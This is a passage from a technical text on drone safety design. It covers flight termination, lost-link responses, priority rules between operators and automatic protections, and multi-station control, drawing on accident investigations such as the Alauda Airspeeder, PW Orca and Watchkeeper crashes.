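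The operator's reaction time adds to the distance. If the operator takes 2 s to react and the radio link takes 0.2 s in each direction, the drone flies another 36 m before its motors stop and lands about 88 m beyond the point where the trouble began. With a 5 m/s tailwind, its ground speed is 20 m/s, and it travels 70 m during the fall alone. Air resistance would usually shorten these distances, but its effect on a tumbling drone is hard to model, so a calculation that leaves it out is a useful starting point for deciding how much ground to keep clear.

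The drone would hit the ground with about 4,200 joules of energy. The AAIB cites an industry tool under which a blunt 5 kg object could kill a person after falling about 3 m, when it has roughly 140 joules. It also cites a European limit of 80 joules for certain drones that are allowed to fly intentionally over uninvolved people. Cutting the motors at 60 m is therefore acceptable only where there is almost certainly nobody below.

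If a parachute lowers the drone at 5 m/s, the descent from 60 m takes 12 s, and a 5 m/s wind carries the drone 60 m sideways. The parachute doesn't shrink the footprint, but it reduces the impact energy to about 150 joules, which could still injure somebody. It also needs enough height to open.

### The Alauda accident and independent termination

Termination is the last resort when the flight controller has failed or no longer responds, so it must work without the flight controller. The Australian company Alauda believed its Airspeeder Mk II, a 95 kg quadcopter 3 m long, had such a system. On 4 July 2019, the company flew the aircraft at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England in front of about 200 guests.

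The remote pilot lost control about 65 s after take-off. He told the maintenance controller beside him, who tried the kill switch, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 ft and entered airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. After more than four minutes its battery ran down and it fell, hitting a field 40 m from occupied houses and 700 m outside its permitted area. The impact energy was about 24,800 joules. Nobody was hurt, which the AAIB attributed to luck.

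The kill switch had its own battery and used a different radio frequency from the pilot's controls, but its electronics shared a box with the flight controller. It worked by opening a relay, an electrically operated switch, in the flight controller's power supply. Without power, the flight controller would stop sending commands to the motors, and they would stop. The relay was normally closed, so if the kill switch lost power, the relay stayed closed and the aircraft kept flying.

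Alauda chose this wiring so that a fault in the kill switch would not bring down a healthy aircraft. The disadvantage was that nobody could tell a failed kill switch from a working one until they needed it, because the radio link ran in one direction only and the aircraft could not report that it had stopped receiving the signal. The crew had tested the switch successfully before take-off, but they had surveyed radio coverage across the flying area only for the pilot's controls.

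The shared box had also been through a hard landing in another airframe the day before. The team moved it to the accident aircraft without a detailed inspection. After the crash, investigators found that the relay and a battery lead had come off the kill switch's circuit board. Once they reattached these parts, the switch worked every time. The AAIB could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control, but considered radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system likely.

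The AAIB suggested two changes. A "normally open" relay would have cut power to the flight controller if the kill switch failed, and an automatic trigger could have activated the switch as soon as the control link was lost. Either change would have made the aircraft fall sooner, which was safer over ground that the organisers had cleared. On a drone inspecting a bridge above traffic, a loose connector in the same wiring could cause a fatal accident. A termination device that constantly reports its condition is better there, so that the drone lands under control if the device stops responding.

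Shared causes of failure can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose the control link and the kill switch each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both occur on one flight in a million. If one control-link failure in ten has a cause that also disables the kill switch, such as damage to a shared box, both occur on about one flight in 10,000. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a designer should look for shared causes before trying to make either part more reliable.

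The example drone's TERMINATE mode runs on the flight controller, so it would fail if the controller failed. An independent system would need its own battery, receiver, antenna and switch for cutting power to the motors, all mounted away from the flight controller. If it also acts automatically at a boundary, it needs its own source of position, because a shared satellite receiver could give both systems the same wrong position. The crew should test the system at the far edge of the flying area as well as beside the launch point.

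Even a perfect kill switch would have left the crew little time at Goodwood. The UK Civil Aviation Authority had limited the aircraft to 11 m/s and a height of 20 m. At those limits, it would travel 22 m after losing power. The buffer zone was 45 m wide, so if the aircraft was at the edge of its display area and heading for the spectators, the crew had 2.1 s to recognise the problem and activate the switch. The pilot had to notice the loss of control and tell his colleague, who then had to type a command on a laptop. The aircraft also reached 25 m/s during the display. At that speed, it would have travelled 50 m after losing power, crossing the whole buffer zone even if the crew had reacted instantly.

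### Losing the link

In a lost-link abort, the operator can no longer reach the drone, so it has to detect the loss and select a response by itself. The Airspeeder had no automatic abort for a lost link. When it lost its control signal, it levelled itself and kept its last throttle setting, which happened to make it climb. Alauda had intended the levelling and fixed throttle to give the pilot time to regain the link.

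An aircraft with more energy can go much further. The AAIB mentions a 25 kg experimental drone that flew away during a test in Latvia in May 2020. It had enough fuel for 90 hours at about 70 km/h, a potential range of about 6,300 km. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's international airport while they searched. The drone was found in a tree in a forest on 15 May, 13 days after its last confirmed position.

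Most designs start a timer when messages stop arriving. According to the ATSB, the DJI Inspire 2 starts its automatic return after more than 3 s without a control signal, if it has a home point and a working compass. In 3 s, the example drone flies 45 m at cruise speed. A much shorter timer would cause needless returns whenever the radio signal faded briefly. The heartbeat comes only once a second, so 3 s is about three missed heartbeats.

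How long the drone should wait before responding to a lost link depends on the mode. In MANUAL, the drone is following stick commands that arrive many times a second, so it should brake after perhaps half a second without one. In MISSION, the policy can fly safely for longer without new commands, but the operator cannot stop it while the link is down. One reasonable sequence is to hold after 3 s without a link and return after 10 s if the drone passes the energy check.

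An automatic return does not guarantee a safe landing. Between 2017 and 2020, the ATSB received reports of 55 data-link occurrences involving DJI drones, all of types whose manuals describe an automatic return. In 43 of them, the drone collided with terrain. These numbers exaggerate the failure rate, because an operator whose drone loses its link and flies home safely has little reason to report it, but they show that the function often fails to prevent an accident.

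The return route must also suit the drone's current position. A straight line home may be clear at the start of an inspection but blocked by a tower ten minutes later. The drone should update its lost-link route as the mission progresses, and the operator should be able to see the current route on the map before the drone needs it. The aircraft must also be able to fly the route. The Predator B that crashed near Nogales had a lost-link route but no engine power to follow it.

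### Two lost-link responses that went wrong

A fault in the lost-link software is especially dangerous because it appears when the operator cannot correct it. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter with a maximum weight of about 1,400 kg, at Patuxent River in Maryland. The Navy told FlightGlobal that its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter should then have returned to base, but it flew north-west. According to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, it covered about 23 miles at 2,000 ft and entered the outer part of the restricted airspace around Washington.

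The operators regained control by switching to another ground station and then commanded a landing at nearby Webster Field. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that the aircraft was out of control for about 20 minutes. No other aircraft had to change course. The Navy blamed a software fault and restricted further flights. The Register's *'Software error' sends droid off military reservation* (2010) reported that a user's action had also contributed.

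The second ground station was a valuable backup, but it would have been useless if the helicopter's own radio had failed. A geofence that worked separately from the return software could have detected that the aircraft was going the wrong way, but it would then have needed a safe response. Ordering the helicopter to hover or to land at a stored site would have been better than dropping an aircraft of that weight on Maryland, if enough of its navigation still worked.

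A drone show in Sydney failed on 25 May 2026 while about 1,000 drones were performing above Cockle Bay, part of Darling Harbour. Their operator, SkyMagic, told SBS News, for *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, that an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" had made the drones' positions less accurate. Some drones began landing automatically. Those that reached the geofence shut down and fell into the water.

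Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reported that the show lost 89 drones, of which 83 fell into the water and six came down on a boardwalk. No injuries were reported. SkyMagic's own account was that the system had reacted "appropriately and safely" and that no drone had escaped the safety boundary. The ATSB (2026) classed the accident as a data-link occurrence and expected to complete its investigation in the last quarter of the year.

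If SkyMagic's account is right, the drones first tried to land, then resorted to the more severe abort of stopping their motors when they reached the edge of the permitted area. Over a harbour with an exclusion zone, losing a drone is better than letting it fly into a crowd. But landing accurately and detecting the boundary both depend on position data, which had become unreliable. A drone whose position reading is off by 20 m may stop its motors 20 m past the boundary.

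A moving drone also lands beyond the fence that triggers termination, so the example drone's fence must be at least 52 m inside the edge of the cleared ground, or 70 m with the 5 m/s tailwind, plus an allowance for position error. Regulators set their own containment requirements, but these don't change how far the drone travels after its motors stop.

### When the link comes back

The original mission may still be unsafe to resume after the link is restored. Suppose the example drone loses contact 4 km from home, hovers for 10 s, starts to return and regains the signal after 100 m. If it then resumes its mission automatically, it flies back into the same dead spot. Each cycle takes about 23 s and uses 4.5 Wh. In still air with 100 Wh left, the drone would begin to use up its safety margin during the fourth cycle.

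A safer rule is for the drone to keep returning until the operator gives a new command. The ground station should first show the drone's current mode and position, and the drone should reject any command issued before the link failed. It should wait for several seconds of steady contact before treating the link as restored, but a command to hold or land should take effect immediately.

Some missions include expected gaps in contact, such as when a survey drone passes behind a hill. The drone could not finish the job if it had to return each time, so automatic continuation has a legitimate use. The operator can approve these gaps before take-off, with a place and a maximum duration for each. If a gap is expected to last 30 s and contact has not resumed after 40 s, the drone should begin its lost-link response.

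## Deciding whose command wins

The example drone may start flying home because its battery is low just as the operator orders it to hold for a passing helicopter. It cannot do both, so it needs a priority rule, which determines the command that takes effect when commands conflict. The designer can rank the operator first, rank the automatic protections first, or let the ranking change with the drone's state.

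The table applies each rule to three conflicts. In the first, the operator is steering by hand towards a mast that is barely visible on the video. In the second, the drone is under a bridge when glare from the water disrupts its downward-facing height sensor, and the ground-collision protection commands a climb. In the third, the battery is nearly empty and the drone starts to land on a river, 150 m from the bank.

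| Rule | Steering towards a mast | Faulty sensor under a bridge | Low battery over a river |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator always wins | The drone hits the mast | The operator stops the climb | The operator reaches the bank, or tries to fly too far and crashes |
| Protections always win | The drone brakes | The drone climbs into the bridge deck | The drone lands in the river |
| The ranking depends on the state | The drone brakes | The drone disregards the sensor, if it detects the fault | The drone keeps descending while the operator steers it to the bank |

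### The case for each rule

If the operator's command always wins, the operator can rescue the drone from faults that nobody foresaw. This rule is easy to learn, works the same way in every mode, and makes one person responsible for the flight. It fails when the operator has the wrong information or reacts too late.

Protections that always override the operator make up for slow or distracted responses. Airliners provide some evidence for this rule. Their traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, recommends a manoeuvre for the pilots to fly. According to the *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, pilots often do not respond exactly as expected, which reduces the safety benefit of TCAS. Its proposed solution is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. This supports automatic execution, but it doesn't show that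 pilots who disagree with an alert are usually wrong. Under this rule, a protection would also override the operator when its sensor is faulty.

The river conflict is harder to settle because either the operator's command or the drone's may be the right one. The drone needs 11.7 Wh to land from 60 m and keeps a 30% margin, so it starts landing when about 15 Wh remain. Flying 150 m to the bank first takes 10 s and uses 2 Wh, so an operator who insists on it saves the drone. But if the operator insists on a jetty 400 m away, the flight there uses 5 Wh, and the motors stop during the descent with the drone still 9 m up.

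However, the two commands only partly conflict, because the battery limits how long the drone can stay up, while the operator cares where it comes down. If the operator can steer sideways at 5 m/s while the descent continues, the drone reaches the bank in 30 s with 30 m of height left, and the detour uses no extra energy.

A ranking that depends on the state can include compromises like this, and the best-known successful example is in a fighter jet. But the software has to identify the state correctly and the operator has to know the current ranking, which creates new opportunities for mode confusion. Such a ranking is also much harder to check than a rule that fits in one sentence.

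### How Auto GCAS ranks its own purpose last

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls up at 5g. The pilot may be disoriented, or unconscious after a hard turn. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16 fleet in 2014. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

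*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out the system's requirements in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm. A recovery must not leave the aircraft uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. The system must stay inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and whenever a subsystem it relies on has failed.
2. Do not interfere. The system must stay inactive during landings and tell the pilot when a recovery starts and ends. The pilot must be able to turn it off or choose a lower level of protection.
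3. Prevent collisions. The system must start a recovery when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain, including a buffer, and must stop as soon as the aircraft is clear.

Auto GCAS puts avoiding collisions last among its priorities because a recovery based on bad data can cause the crash it should prevent. If the attitude reading is upside down, a "pull up" recovery steers the aircraft into the ground. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction*, a system that cannot verify its attitude data therefore inhibits itself, which leaves the pilot to fly without its protection.

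The second requirement needs a definition of interference. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 s, measured back from the moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. A recovery that starts within that limit does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The pilot has complete authority during normal flying, and the system takes over only when almost no time is left to act. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes many collision avoidance systems as supervisors of this kind.

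One pilot in a study of the system thought pilots would probably switch it off after a single false recovery. If so, ranking collision avoidance last may prevent more collisions than ranking it first. This is a plausible explanation of the system's success, but nobody has tested it by flying a fleet with the order reversed.

According to a hazard record at NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team on an experimental F-16 first let the pilot override an automatic recovery at any time, because pilots insisted on having final authority. But overriding it for just 0.3 s in the wrong direction used hundreds of feet of extra height. The team then locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery, while still allowing a harder pull. A startled twitch therefore had no effect, but the pilot could still deliberately cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the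 control stick or pushing the stick with a force of 19 lb (about 85 N).

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study of small civil aircraft sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires a manual disconnect that gives the pilot control immediately. It also separates nuisance activations, which are unnecessary but harmless, from unsafe ones, which become dangerous unless the pilot acts in time. By that test, a drone's stop in open air for an obstacle that isn't there is a nuisance, but a climb caused by a false height reading is unsafe if there is a bridge above the drone.

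Unlike an F-16, a quadcopter can stop in midair, so the example drone's protections should brake the drone or halt its descent, but never start a climb. They also need a rule for returning control to the operator. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a clear course. The quadcopter should stay stopped until the operator centres the stick. If it released control as soon as it stopped, an operator still holding the stick forward would make it creep towards the mast and brake repeatedly.

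### How PX4 and ArduPilot rank failsafes

When several failsafes trigger together, PX4 carries out the most severe action. If losing the operator's stick signal triggers Return and losing the ground station triggers Land, a drone that loses both will land. This rule is easy to predict, but the most severe action is not always the safest. Over a river, Return is better than Land as long as the battery lasts.

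Whether a failsafe or the operator wins depends on timing. The drone hovers before most PX4 failsafes act, which gives the operator a chance to select another mode. A designer can lengthen this delay for flights with a patchy signal or set it to zero. A 5 s delay uses about 1 Wh in the example drone.

The delay also affects what happens if the fault clears. For instance, PX4 can trigger a return when two satellite receivers give conflicting readings. If the readings agree again during the hold, the drone carries on with its mission, but if the return has already started, the drone keeps returning. An operator who looks at the screen a few seconds late could therefore find the drone either on its mission or on its way back.

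Some failsafes leave the operator in control but change what the controls do. If a multicopter loses its position fix in Position mode, PX4 switches it to Altitude mode, which holds its height but not its position against the wind. If it also lacks a usable height estimate, PX4 switches it to Stabilized mode, in which the operator must control the height too. In an automatic mode, PX4 tries Return, then Land, and finally a plain descent, depending on what data it still has.

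A failsafe may also be inactive without anyone noticing. PX4 can send the drone home when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed for the return trip. In a common set-up, it can estimate the remaining time only if someone has entered the battery capacity. Without the estimate, this failsafe never triggers and PX4 gives no warning, although the simpler battery-level failsafe still works.

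PX4's response to a command to stop the motors depends on which switch the operator uses. The kill switch stops them at once, even in flight. Returning the switch within 5 s restarts them, but the example drone would hit the ground 3.5 s after losing power at 60 m. The arm/disarm switch, which normally starts and stops the motors on the ground, can also stop them in flight, but only in a few manual modes such as Stabilized. In Position mode and all automatic modes, PX4 ignores it until the drone has landed.

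With this many rules, a designer may not be able to predict the result from the settings alone. PX4's *Failsafe Simulation* runs the vehicle's own failsafe code in a web browser. The designer enters a vehicle type, a commanded mode and a set of faults, and sees when the failsafe logic replaces that mode.

ArduPilot's failsafes vary by type of vehicle. ArduPilot's *Pilot Control Failsafe* covers underwater vehicles, which a pilot can steer by radio control, a joystick at the ground station, or both. This failsafe triggers when both kinds of input have been missing for longer than a set time. But if the separate radio failsafe is on, the pilot control failsafe never activates, and losing the joystick signal alone triggers nothing. Turning on one failsafe can therefore disable another, though these rules do not show how an ArduPilot drone would behave.

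### Two ground stations, one drone

A crew may have several operators who send conflicting commands. If two ground stations steer the same drone and it follows the newest message, it may obey neither operator, or it may mostly obey the one whose station sends messages faster, whoever that is. Suppose one operator steers east at 4 m/s to avoid a mast while the other steers west at 4 m/s. If their messages alternate evenly, the commands cancel out and the drone barely moves. If the first station sends 20 messages a second and the second sends five, the first station's command is in force about 88% of the time, and the drone moves east at roughly 3 m/s.

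Neither PX4 nor ArduPilot necessarily prevents several ground stations from commanding the same drone. In *Multiple instances of QGC for a single drone*, a PX4 forum thread, a user wants some stations to be read-only, and a reply recommends adding access control somewhere in the system. ArduPilot has a setting that limits control to one station's identification number, but unless it is turned on, any station can command the vehicle.

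MAVLink's *Dialect* contains draft messages for sharing control in an orderly way:

1. The drone broadcasts a message called CONTROL_STATUS about once a second and whenever control changes. It names the station in control and states whether another may take over freely.
2. A second station asks for control with the command MAV_CMD_REQUEST_OPERATOR_CONTROL. If nobody is in control, or takeover is free, the drone grants the request.
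3. Otherwise the drone rejects the request and notifies the station in control, whose operator may release control or permit a takeover.
4. If that operator permits a takeover, the second station has 10 s to ask again before the permission lapses.

The same command can release control. The drone should reject commands from any ground station other than the one in control, except requests for control. Under the draft, the pilots are supposed to coordinate the handover between themselves. Davidsastresas (2025), a QGroundControl developer, notes that the protocol assumes cooperation and does not cover security.

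This procedure suits a planned change of operator, but it is too slow for an emergency, since the example drone flies 150 m in 10 s. An observer who sees a helicopter before the operator does cannot order the drone to hold without obtaining control. The designer must also allow for a ground station that freezes while in control, because the request for permission would then go to a computer that cannot answer. One solution is for the drone to release control once that station's heartbeat has been missing for 3 s.

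The ArduPilot developer peterbarker doubted that the scheme's messages were fit for purpose, and pointed out that only one station at a time should be able to stream position commands, which a simple timeout could also enforce. *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) implements a revised version with one primary station and several secondary ones. Only the primary can steer the drone manually, but the secondaries can send other commands and missions.

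The revision helps the observer with the helicopter, but it also lets more people interfere. The request can specify the secondaries only as an unbroken range of identification numbers, so a crew that enters 200 and 254 also admits the 53 numbers in between. QGroundControl's new screen warns about this. The developers' list also includes letting a station take control automatically when someone moves its joystick far enough. That would be quick in an emergency, but someone could also take control of the drone by accidentally knocking the joystick.

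For the example drone, any station on a list drawn up before the flight can order HOLD, but only the station in control can give any other command. An unnecessary hold uses a little energy, and the operator in control can cancel it at once.

### A switch left in the wrong position

The crash of a Phoenix Wings Orca shows that a second controller can bring down a healthy aircraft even when nobody touches that controller in flight. The AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025) describes a 38.9 kg drone with eight electric motors that was flying between a farm and a field beside Coventry Hospital, about 2.8 km apart, on 25 March 2025. The remote pilot supervised from a computer some miles away. A safety pilot at the hospital had a short-range controller that could take over the flight, terminate it, or "disarm" the aircraft by cutting power to the motors. A third crew member at the farm had a controller for take-off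 and landing.

About halfway through the sixth flight, the motors stopped at a height of 60 m. The aircraft stalled and fell into woodland open to the public, about 250 m from an outdoor activity centre. Nobody was hurt. All three people with controllers said they had made no selections in the period before the aircraft went out of control.

The recorded data are consistent with this. The safety pilot's switch was at "arm" when the aircraft left the controller's range on the previous leg. When the aircraft came back into range almost ten minutes later, the switch was at "disarm", and the motors lost power almost immediately. Under the operator's procedures, the safety pilot set the switch to "disarm" after each landing and back to "arm" before the next take-off, even when the aircraft was out of range. According to the AAIB, the switch most likely stayed at "disarm" after the landing at the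 farm. The crew's checklist did not require them to compare the two controllers' settings.

The manufacturer had foreseen this situation and designed the aircraft to ignore a "disarm" signal until it had detected the switch moving from "disarm" to "arm" and back again. But in November 2024 the manufacturer added a software filter with a 200 ms delay to remove brief glitches from the controller's signal. It did not test the new software on an aircraft that came into range of a controller already set to "disarm". When it ran that test after the accident, the filter caused the aircraft to disarm immediately.

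Disarming also disabled the parachute, which normally deploys automatically when the aircraft descends faster than 2,000 feet a minute. This aircraft reached about 3,000. The AAIB says the parachute would have deployed had it not been disabled, but there was little height to spare. The aircraft manufacturer says the parachute needs at least 60 m to be fully effective, and the parachute's maker says 40 m. An aircraft falling freely from 60 m drops about 5 m before it reaches the triggering speed. The operator had not realised that disarming disabled the parachute, although a sentence in the manual implied it.

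The manufacturer corrected the filter and told the AAIB that it was considering software the operator had requested to prevent manual disarming in flight. The operator added a check that both controllers match. The manufacturer also argued that the safety pilot was unnecessary, since no other operator of the type used one. Removing the second controller would have prevented this accident but also removed a backup. It would be better to keep the controller and prevent it from disarming the aircraft in flight, as PX4 does with its arm/disarm switch in automatic modes.

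A transmitter repeats the command set by a switch for as long as the transmitter is on, whereas a button press is a single event at a known time. The Orca acted on a repeated switch command that the safety pilot had probably given for an aircraft on the ground, up to eight and a half minutes earlier. When a controller comes into range, the software should therefore use the first reading only to record the switch's position, and wait until somebody moves the switch before acting.

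### Late, repeated and out-of-order commands

Stick positions are standing commands too, and they go out of date quickly. PX4 keeps flying on the last known stick position until its timeout expires, so its documentation recommends a short timeout. A radio receiver can hide outdated input by repeating the last valid data. A draft message in MAVLink includes the time of the last real update and a flag for data that may be out of date. The flight controller has to check both to distinguish a repeated stick position from a stick the operator is holding still.

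Single commands need other safeguards, partly because of the ambiguous acknowledgements that Mathieu described. If a long-running command is sent again before it finishes, the receiver is supposed to reject the second one as busy under MAVLink, even if it contains new settings. The operator has to cancel the first command before sending the new one, which is awkward in a hurry.

The example drone attaches three pieces of information to every command:

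- A control number, which goes up by one whenever control passes to another station. The drone rejects a command with an old control number, so a delayed message from the previous operator has no effect. A HOLD from another listed station is exempt from this check.
- A sequence number, which goes up with each new command from the same station. A resent command keeps its original number.
- A time, which the drone uses to reject commands more than 3 s old.

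The sequence number prevents a resent Return from undoing a takeover. If Return is command 41 and the takeover is command 42, the drone rejects a late copy of 41 and stays in MANUAL. If 41 arrives twice with no other command in between, the drone acknowledges it again without restarting the return. The acknowledgement includes the sequence number, so the ground station can match it to the command the drone accepted.

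The 3 s limit on a command's age follows from the link delays. The drone can put its own time in its once-a-second status message, and the ground station can copy the latest value into each command, so the two clocks don't need to agree. This timestamp may be 1.2 s old when the operator presses a button, and the command takes another 0.2 s to arrive, so a 1 s limit would reject good commands on a healthy link. With resends every 0.5 s, the timestamp is at most 2.9 s old when the third resend arrives. The limit also matches the 3 s after which the drone treats the link as lost, so a command from before the failure cannot take effect afterwards.

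These checks can block an abort. If a ground station restarts and begins counting from 1 again, the drone will reject everything the station sends, including a command to land. After a restart, the station must obtain a new control number before it can command the drone, and its screen must show that it cannot command the drone until then. The independent termination system should not depend on these numbers.

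### The example drone's priority table

The table below ranks the commands and events that can affect the example drone in flight. When two conflict, the higher row wins. The table ranks new commands separately from standing ones, so a new command can override most failsafes, but stick input that the operator was already holding cannot. To override a failsafe with the sticks, the operator must centre them and then move them again. Unlike in PX4, this works even when the failsafe has just begun.

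The obstacle protection relies on two different sensors. If they disagree, the drone warns the operator and limits its speed to 3 m/s, from which it can stop in 1.5 m. An operator who needs to go closer can use a separate command, the protection inhibit, but this has its own risks, as the Master Override on the British Army's Watchkeeper showed.

In the example that opened this section, the drone had to return home, but the operator wanted it to wait for a helicopter. The drone rejects a new HOLD command because it no longer has enough energy to wait and still fly home with its margin. The operator can still take over and hover in MANUAL, which keeps a person involved while the energy runs down. Determining whether the table covers every combination of events requires a formal proof.

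| Rank | Command or event | What the drone does | What the operator can still do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator gives the guarded termination command | TERMINATE | Nothing | This command has to work even when the rest of the software is wrong |
| 2 | The drone crosses the outer fence, according to the termination system's own position source | TERMINATE | Nothing | There may be people beyond the cleared ground, and a false reading inside it costs only the drone |
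| 3 | Both sensors detect an obstacle too close ahead | Brakes and stays stopped until the operator centres the stick; any descent continues | Steer away, or inhibit the protection | Braking on board avoids the link delay, and a false stop does little harm |
| 4 | The battery has only enough energy to land, plus 30% | LAND | Steer sideways, or pause the descent for up to 18 s in total | The drone must come down soon, but the operator may see a better place |
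| 5 | The drone loses its position | LAND, or MANUAL without position hold if the operator is steering | Choose either of these | HOLD, RETURN and MISSION all need a position |
| 6 | The operator gives a new command to take over, hold, return or land | Enters that mode; refuses HOLD or diverts instead of returning if the energy check fails | Give another command | The operator may know about a danger that the sensors cannot detect |
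| 7 | The battery has only enough energy to get home, plus 30% | HOLD for 5 s, then RETURN, or divert if home is out of range | Take over or land, which may mean giving up the trip home | Waiting uses up the choices, but home is not always the safest place |
| 8 | The drone loses its link outside an approved gap | Brakes after 0.5 s if in MANUAL; otherwise HOLD after 3 s; RETURN after 10 s in either case | Order a hold or landing as soon as contact returns, and anything else once it is steady | Nobody can correct the drone's course while the link is down |
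| 9 | The drone crosses the inner fence | HOLD | Take over | Crossing it may be the safest way to avoid an aircraft, and the outer fence still works |
| 10 | The operator hands control back while no protection or failsafe is active | MISSION | Override the policy again | The mission should resume because the operator chose it, and not because a fault cleared |
| 11 | The operator is holding a stick or has left an earlier selection in place | Continues as before | Give a new command | The operator may have given it before the situation changed |
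| 12 | The mission policy sends a destination | Flies there in MISSION | Override the policy | The policy is the hardest part to verify, so everything else must be able to stop it |

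## Switching off automatic protections: the Watchkeeper crashes

A priority rule can only rank protections that are switched on, and a protection that an operator has inhibited cannot block a dangerous command. Two British Army Watchkeepers, WK031 in October 2014 and WK006 in November 2015, crashed on landing after their crews had selected an inhibit called Master Override. The second crash is more useful to a designer because the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) sets out the landing software's rules and times each approach to a fraction of a second. WK006's computer registered a touchdown that had not happened, the opposite of WK050's later failure to register a real one.

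### How the aircraft registers a landing

A Watchkeeper weighs up to 500 kg, and its crew cannot move its control surfaces directly. They send commands to an onboard computer, which does the flying. The computer does not use a wheel switch to detect the runway. Thales, the manufacturer, had seen such switches fail on an earlier drone and expected rough landing strips to damage them, so the software infers a touchdown from height and motion. A normal landing goes as follows:

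1. At the "connect point", about 110 m up, the computer lowers the flaps, switches on two laser altimeters and steers onto a 3° glide path.
2. At the "underrun point", between 500 m and 2,000 m before touchdown, it uses the laser heights to correct the GPS height.
3. At 7 m it flattens the glide path and lines the aircraft up with the runway.
4. When the lasers read less than 1 m, it opens a time window in which it can register a touchdown.
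5. After a touchdown and any bounce, it declares the aircraft on the ground and uses the tail to push the nose down, so that the nosewheel grips the runway.

The touchdown test in step 4 subtracts the pitch rate, in degrees per second, from a measure of vertical acceleration in m/s². If the result stays above 7 for 0.1 s, the computer registers a touchdown. On a real landing, the main wheels jolt the aircraft upwards while the nose drops, so the acceleration is positive, the pitch rate is negative and the result is large. But a sharp enough nose-down movement can pass the test in mid-air. At a pitch rate of −12° per second, the result is 8 even if the acceleration term is −4.

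The test therefore relies on the window staying shut until the aircraft is about to land. The window depends only on the laser heights, which the computer accepts from step 1.

### Twenty reasons to abort

During an approach, the computer can abort the landing for any of 20 reasons, such as poor GPS accuracy, a deviation from the glide path or a hard bounce. The aircraft then climbs to a go-around point, and the computer resets its touchdown record to "in air". The crew can also abort the landing by pressing a key.

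One automatic abort triggers if the aircraft is not rolling freely along the runway within 2.8 s of the first laser reading below 1 m. This limit is the sum of four settings: 0.1 s to open the window, then 0.3 s, 0.9 s and 1.5 s.

Before landing, the crew can select inhibits, which the Army calls "overrides", for 12 of the 20 causes of an automatic abort. Two of them had their functions swapped, a known problem listed in the aircraft's documentation. The inhibit named Altitude Deviation suppressed the abort for being too close to the ground, and Ground Proximity suppressed the abort for leaving the glide path vertically. Crews worked around this by following their reference cards, which told them to select Altitude Deviation in low cloud. Anyone who went by the name on the screen instead would have switched off the wrong protection, and a software update that corrected the names would have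 made the card wrong.

The other eight causes, including the timeout, had no inhibit of their own. The only way to suppress them was Master Override, which suppressed every abort except the crew's.

### Three approaches in thirteen minutes

WK006 took off from Boscombe Down, in southern England, at 11:06 on 2 November 2015 on a training flight for two newly qualified operators. Fog covered the airfield. By the time the aircraft returned, the ground radar that normally guides landings was out of service, so it had to land by GPS. The cloud base was below 100 ft. At 15:33:40 the crew selected Altitude Deviation, as the cards instructed, and it stayed selected until the aircraft crashed 17 minutes later.

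The laser altimeters work up to 30 m according to the aircraft's manual, or 50 m according to their maker, so they could not have measured the ground from the connect point. Their beams reflected off the cloud just below the aircraft, and the computer accepted the readings as heights.

| | First approach | Second approach | Third approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft reaches the connect point | 15:38:04.0 | 15:42:54.0 | 15:49:46.0 |
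| Laser heights | 0.53 m and 0.85 m | 0.25 m and 0.78 m | 0.34 m and 0.94 m |
| Computer registers a touchdown | No | 15:42:55.3 | 15:49:47.2 |
| Timeout | 15:38:07.8 | 15:42:56.8 | 15:49:48.8 |
| Response to the timeout | Automatic abort | Automatic abort | None, because of Master Override |
| Computer declares the aircraft on the ground | No | No | 15:49:49.5, at 325 ft |

On the first approach, the computer falsely detected ground proximity about 2.7 s before the timeout. Without the Altitude Deviation inhibit, it would have aborted the approach at that point. The timeout still caught the error, and the crew's screens showed the caution LAND STATUS TIMEOUT.

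The crew wanted to be sure that the aircraft had received their original command, so they sent LAND again 21 s after the abort, a natural response to a timeout message. They expected the aircraft to rejoin the approach, but in this state LAND restarted the whole landing route, and the aircraft turned right, towards the first waypoint. The crew aborted manually 6 s later, and the aircraft turned back towards the go-around point.

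On the second and third approaches, the aircraft reached the connect point above its glide path and pitched down sharply to join it. That movement passed the touchdown test, so the computer registered a touchdown and, 0.05 s later, a bounce. On the second approach, the timeout then aborted the landing, which also cleared the false touchdown.

The crew selected Master Override at 15:45:40. On the third approach, the override suppressed the timeout, and 0.7 s after the abort should have begun, the computer registered the aircraft as on the ground when it was 325 ft up.

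The aircraft followed its glide path down for most of the next minute, and nothing looked wrong. When it reached the underrun point at 136 ft, the lasers read 0.58 m and 1.61 m. The computer compared these readings with each other and with the GPS height, found that they disagreed, and disqualified both. But it kept the "on ground" record it had derived from them.

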